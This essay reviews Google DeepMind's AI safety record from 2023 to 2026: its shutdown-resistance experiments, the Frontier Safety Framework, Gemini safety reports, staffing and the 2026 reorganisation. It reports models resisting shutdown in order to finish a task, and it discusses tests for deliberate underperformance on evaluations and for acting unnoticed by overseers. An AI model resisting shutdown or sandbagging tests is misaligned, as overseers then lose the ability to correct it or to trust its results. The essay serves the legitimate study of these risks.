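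Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem straight away.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
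| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

When Gemini resisted in the second version, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or save its progress, and often that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions and could not determine which mattered more. They didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought this test too noisy to detect one.

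One commenter replied that this explanation misses the danger. A model that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task is reasoning in just the way that worries people, since shutdown is an obstacle to almost any task and developers can't write an explicit exception for every harmful shortcut. I think both sides can be right. The experiment removes a piece of evidence for a survival drive, but the more general worry about models determined to complete their tasks remains.

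Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It confirms that the wording of instructions strongly affects resistance, but Palisade's own clearer instructions did not eliminate it.

### From capability tests to company policy

In October 2023 Google DeepMind was still deciding how to test for dangerous capabilities. According to Lue (2024), in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, by the following May it had published early tests of deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (also called autonomous replication) and self-reasoning. The tests came from the 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which Shah and colleagues called the broadest set of such tests anyone had published. The company ran them on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the open model Gemma 2. The team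 thought the Gemini 1.5 results were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is meant to set out in advance how the company should respond to bad test results. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind has published four versions of the framework.

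| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | First set of levels, with no commitments |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Clearer safeguards for each level, and a section on misalignment |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added, and levels redefined around the most severe threats |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | "Tracked capability levels" added for less severe risks, with lighter obligations |

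Manipulation is the clearest case of research leading to policy. It was a stated priority in 2023, the subject of a research paper on persuasive AI in 2024, and a risk domain with its own capability level in 2025. Cybersecurity followed a similar path. Google DeepMind (2025) analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, looked for the stages where AI could cut an attacker's costs most, and built a benchmark of 50 challenges. The four main domains in version 3.0 are weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and manipulation, with misalignment as an exploratory fifth. The four do not include autonomous replication, which the company also listed in 2023.

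### The Gemini safety reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) illustrates how the company applies these rules. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's cybersecurity benchmark. In a newer, harder version, it completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had crossed an "alert threshold", an early warning that the critical level may be near, but had not reached the critical level itself. It released the model and kept its cyber safeguards in place.

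The first set of challenges could barely measure further improvement, so the reassurance comes mostly from the second. But a score of zero for complete solutions is less reassuring than it sounds, because the critical level concerns how much a model helps an attacker, and a model can save an attacker a lot of work without completing an attack. To estimate this help, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked one or two experts on each attack what every stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. The method is sensible, but it depends on the judgement of very few people.

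An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another. Google DeepMind had changed the threshold in the meantime to track expected real-world harm more closely. It may well have been right to do so, since its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and gave too little detail to help a novice. But a company that sets its own threshold can also change it to avoid an alert, and outsiders have to take the new calibration largely on trust. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in this domain as a precaution.

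The company also runs exploratory tests of whether a model understands its own situation and could act without its overseers noticing.

Independent groups also tested a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind wrote that their findings agreed with its own, but did not name the groups. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the report asked why not, since known testers could at least confirm the basic facts. The complaint is fair, because security rarely requires hiding a tester's identity, even when it may require withholding what the tester found about weapons.

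Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 before publishing a safety report on it. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. The episode counts against Shah's argument that Google is more likely to keep its commitments because it is cautious about making them.

Google DeepMind's newest full report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), covers the critical capability levels and the tracked levels from version 3.1. It has sections on controlling the model through monitoring and on giving trusted users special access. It also addresses whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, which would undermine every score in the earlier reports.

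### Social harm

The October 2023 document described evaluation at three levels, and manipulation is a good example of why one level isn't enough. A capability test measures whether a model can write a manipulative message. A human interaction test measures whether people who read such messages change their beliefs or decisions. Evaluation at the systemic level looks at what happens to an election or a market when millions of people use the model. A model could do well on the capability test and have little effect on anyone, or it could have a small effect on each person that adds up to a large one.

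A long 2024 study by Google DeepMind's researchers examined the ethics of advanced AI assistants, including value alignment, manipulation and persuasion. Further papers looked at persuasion and at when people are justified in trusting an assistant. The work on persuasion distinguished process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs when a system bypasses a person's reasoning, whatever the person then does. Outcome harm is the damage that results, such as lost money, injury or weakened democracy.

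The Frontier Safety Framework covers only outcome harm, which results from what people are led to do. It would not cover a chatbot that exploited someone's loneliness to talk them into a sensible purchase. That is reasonable for a policy about catastrophes, but much of the 2023 concern about manipulation and about people treating machines as human was about the process by which a system influences people.

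Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, so it stayed below the alert threshold. A comparison with earlier models can show that the risk isn't growing, but not that it was small to begin with. Google DeepMind calls this area of research nascent and its own assessment exploratory. Shah and Farquhar list a fuller study by a partner team, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, among the research behind these assessments.

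The safety reports contain some evidence on human interaction beyond manipulation. For example, Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work more than the internet does. The reports contain much less evidence at the systemic level. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists geopolitical and economic upheaval among the dangers of automated AI research, but the company doesn't try to quantify these dangers because they are too abstract and have no precedent.

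Progress on the remaining priorities from 2023 has been uneven. Google extended its SynthID watermark from images to text, audio and video, and released the text version as open-source software in 2024. The watermark can identify only material from systems that use it. On privacy, Google released VaultGemma in 2025, a small open model whose training method limits how much the model can reveal about any single passage in its training data.

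Progress towards more representative and inclusive AI is harder to track. By October 2024 the company had a team called Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on training methods that respect a range of values and viewpoints. The team's existence shows that staff were assigned to this aim, but a change to Gemini traceable to the people consulted would be much better evidence of progress.

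## Staff, money and outside assessments

By the summer of 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment Team had nearly doubled in size since the start of 2023. Shah and colleagues reported that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. They gave no headcount, so these percentages don't show how many people the team added.

The growth rates also don't measure the team's share of the company's staff. Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023, so the rest of the company was growing too. If the rest had also grown by 90%, safety researchers' share of the staff would not have changed.

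### People, money and computing power

In early 2025, when his team was hiring, Shah thought Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team, and that OpenAI's had been about the size of his own before people started to leave. He was "pretty unsure" whether Google had spent more on his team than the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent on technical AGI safety. He counted only the operating costs of people motivated by AGI safety in particular. That leaves out a lot of relevant work at Google, such as research on robustness and governance, and support for outside testers.

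Shah said that none of the team's projects was short of computing power, and guessed that a small percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in computing power. If so, a promise from Google DeepMind in 2023 to reserve a share of its computing power for alignment would have done little for this team, though a promise about staff numbers might have helped a lot. This could change if AI systems take over much of the safety research, because computing power would then matter more than recruitment.

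Most of the team's researchers choose their own projects, but they have to convince Shah that a project could plausibly reduce risk and find enough colleagues to work on it. Shah guessed that his own views determine about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number made up. A company-wide list like the one from October 2023 therefore probably has little direct effect on what these researchers do, although managers assign more of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework.

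Shah also named six things he hoped the team would achieve by the end of 2025, and expected it to manage four or five:

- Publish a roadmap for AGI safety.
- Develop defences against misuse, and sketch the argument that they are sufficient.
- Build more tests of stealth and self-reasoning, and monitors for deception.
- Study how a model's written reasoning might stop being readable, and how to prevent that.
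- Show that debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic, challenging task.
- Have defences ready that use a model's internal activations and outperform those that use only its behaviour, if only on cost.

The roadmap came out in April 2025. The team has also published tests of stealth, several studies of written reasoning, and its work on probes, but it had not published the debate result by July 2026. Shah's list is much easier to check than the 2023 research section, even though he wrote it to attract job applicants and the company wrote the research section for a government.

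The team was advertising jobs again in July 2026. By then its size was a less reliable measure of Google's effort than it had been two years earlier. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team used to do much of the work on severe risks, but that "a huge number of teams across Google" now share it.

### How a concern reaches the chief executive

If Shah thinks something is wrong with a model, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she raises it one level further and recommends not launching. Pichai can overrule them both. Shah described this route to 80,000 Hours in December 2025, after a listener asked whether his team had a veto.

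Dragan was originally the company's head of safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training. She therefore has considerable power to fix a problem herself, but she is also partly responsible for getting the model finished, and she is the first person Shah has to persuade.

Shah disliked the listener's question because it assumed that the safety team and the company were adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information, and advises outsiders to think of the company as apathetic. Gemini is a single model that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at any of the others. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, and it is most likely to make those that come with exact instructions and evidence that they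 won't harm anything else. Filters outside the model are easier to update.

This convincingly explains why good ideas have to wait, but it is less helpful for the case the listener probably had in mind, in which the safety team believes a model is too dangerous to release and the company badly wants to release it. Shah said that launch schedules are very important to the company, and that his team can ask for more time to run tests but not for "an infinite amount". He would rather separate most dangerous-capability tests from launches, and set the thresholds low enough that a recent result on an earlier model still leaves a margin of safety. The company still tests every model before launch for harmful tendencies, such as inciting violence, and Shah said that bad enough results would stop the launch.

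### The 2026 reorganisation

Morale at Google DeepMind was low by July 2026. Some sources quoted in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) blamed Google's military deal, and others blamed the feeling of always being a step behind competitors. Alex Turner, who had worked on the AGI safety team, had resigned over the military contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and that Google then quietly signed. If that account is right, it is evidence against Shah's view that Google's statements are easier to trust than its rivals'.

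On 5 August, Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since co-founding it, gave up its day-to-day management. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis said the change would let Hassabis concentrate on how AGI turns out for the world while still advising the company. Neither of their messages to staff mentioned the safety teams. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to start a company. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

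Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence because Hassabis had left the post of chief executive and had not been replaced. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, based on interviews with seven people who know how Google develops Gemini, also describes a further loss of autonomy, which Google has been reducing since it bought DeepMind in 2014.

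The change in leadership could help or hurt safety. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for Gemini's success, so he has more reason to resist a delay than a chair without that responsibility would. But he can also order a change to the model directly. Shah had told 80,000 Hours that safety was one of Hassabis's reasons for founding DeepMind, and that the company had paid for an AGI safety team for years without needing to. The team will now have to rely more on executives for whom safety was not a founding purpose.

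In late August, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had seen an internal email, reported that Google was moving the Responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises her report. The team, of about 90 people, tests whether Google's models could help someone with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google scheduled the move for early September as part of a wider reorganisation.

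Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. They also feared it would make risks in new models harder to spot. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

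Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* adds that the team will keep access to DeepMind's computing resources, and that the teams for model behaviour, privacy and security will stay at DeepMind. Daily News is an anonymous news digest, so these details need better confirmation. Shah's team also appears to have stayed.

Google made the same argument about access as the staff in April 2024, when it moved the responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* gave the reason: "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The same reasoning applies to the people who moved out in 2026, though they may not be the ones who moved in 2024. Testers who hear about a new model late, or who can't easily ask its developers how it works, are likely to miss things even if they have access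 to computing resources.

The worry about independence is harder to judge. The team used to answer to people at DeepMind who wanted to launch models, and it now answers to people in global affairs who want governments to think well of Google. Neither group would welcome a finding that Gemini can help someone build a weapon. Some distance from the developers could help, provided the testers kept full access and could publish their findings. But global affairs has a conflict of interest that DeepMind lacked, because it also lobbies governments on how strictly to regulate the risks that the team measures.

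The Responsibility team's work covers two of the priorities from October 2023, dangerous-capability evaluations and the effects of AI on the people who use it. A division outside the laboratory that made the pledge is therefore now responsible for much of that work. Safety reports continued after the move, but the one on Gemini 4 Argon appeared too soon afterwards to show much about the move's effects.

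In September, Josh Engels, who had helped to develop the Gemini probes, left the AGI safety team and warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). His departure and Turner's matter because the team is short of people rather than chips, although two resignations don't show that it is shrinking.

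On 16 September the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for its own and outside researchers to discuss the biggest questions about AGI. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that it aims to make academic research accessible to the public. The first essays on its website include one by Shah and Dragan on why developers should keep AI reasoning readable, and another on economic policy. The institute may improve public debate, but publishing essays does not replace testing models.

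### Publishing and support for outsiders

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, including by delaying some generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months. The safety team still publishes a lot, but Shah and Farquhar note that most of its work on mitigations is unpublished.

There are good reasons to keep some safety research private. For example, a detailed description of a filter helps people who want to get past it. Shah also thinks it might be important for companies to stop their algorithmic advances from spreading, though he is fairly uncertain. But outsiders can't tell whether a paper was withheld for these reasons or because it would embarrass Google.

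The $20 million Digital Futures fund went to policy research. Google named the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an MIT group on the future of work among the first recipients. This focus fits the research questions the company listed in 2023, but the fund did little for technical safety research outside Google.

The safety team has probably helped outside technical researchers more by giving its own time. In early 2025, about ten of its members were doing substantial mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Many came through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. In the two years to July 2026, the team advised on more than 70 outside pieces of work. The team is very short of people, and this help takes significant time from its own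 work.

Mentoring is not outside scrutiny, however. The company's staff choose whom to advise and help shape the projects, so the public can't learn much from these papers about whether Google's own precautions work. The UK's AI Security Institute is better placed to find out, because it has priority access to the company's models and has worked with the safety team on the practical problems of monitoring AI agents that might be working against their developers. The public mostly has to rely on scorecards, though Shah thinks the British and American institutes understand the companies fairly well and pass on what they learn to their governments.

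### What the scorecards measure

The company did better on research than on other areas in both Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments and the Leverhulme review. Both research tests were easy to pass, so the gap may reflect the tests more than the company's strengths.

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind got a C, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. Several of these areas concern what a company has written down or disclosed, so a company could improve its grade without doing any more research, for example by publishing a whistleblowing policy. That would improve its governance, but the overall grade would then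 be a poor measure of whether the company had kept its research priorities.

Counting papers comes closer to measuring research. Shah estimated that Google DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of papers on AGI safety in 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI published fewer. Since he believed that Anthropic had more safety staff, he inferred that his team was more productive per person. He called this a "very dumb baseline", because it ignores the quality of the papers and all the work that companies don't publish. Paper counts have become less useful since then, because the team now concentrates on getting its methods into Google's products and could make Gemini much safer in a year when it publishes less.

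AI Lab Watch, Shah's favourite scorecard, grades companies on how well they guard against existential and other catastrophic risks. At the time of the interview, Zach Stein-Perlman produced it alone, spending perhaps half his time on it, according to Shah. Stein-Perlman reads the companies' governance documents and safety reports closely enough to pick out single sentences that matter. Shah said he believed at least some of the scorecard's conclusions, which he usually can't say of other scorecards, but he wasn't sure it was useful yet. He would like companies to accept it as fair and compete for the top place.

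Companies competing for a good score may learn only to look safe. Shah argues similarly against fixed rules, saying that clever people under pressure "will always get around the rule". A scorecard has some protection against this because its author can notice the trick and change the criteria, but a target for staff or spending has much less. Google could raise its safety headcount just by giving engineers new job titles, and the 2026 reorganisation removed about 90 people from DeepMind's headcount without necessarily changing anyone's work.

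The expert auditors Shah would prefer should be harder to fool. Staff numbers and budgets are still worth publishing, because a large cut is hard to disguise and the figures give auditors a starting point. But some of the most important facts will never appear in a budget or published policy. An auditor could ask members of the Responsibility team whether they still see new Gemini models as early as they did before September 2026, and whether anyone in global affairs has asked them to soften a result.
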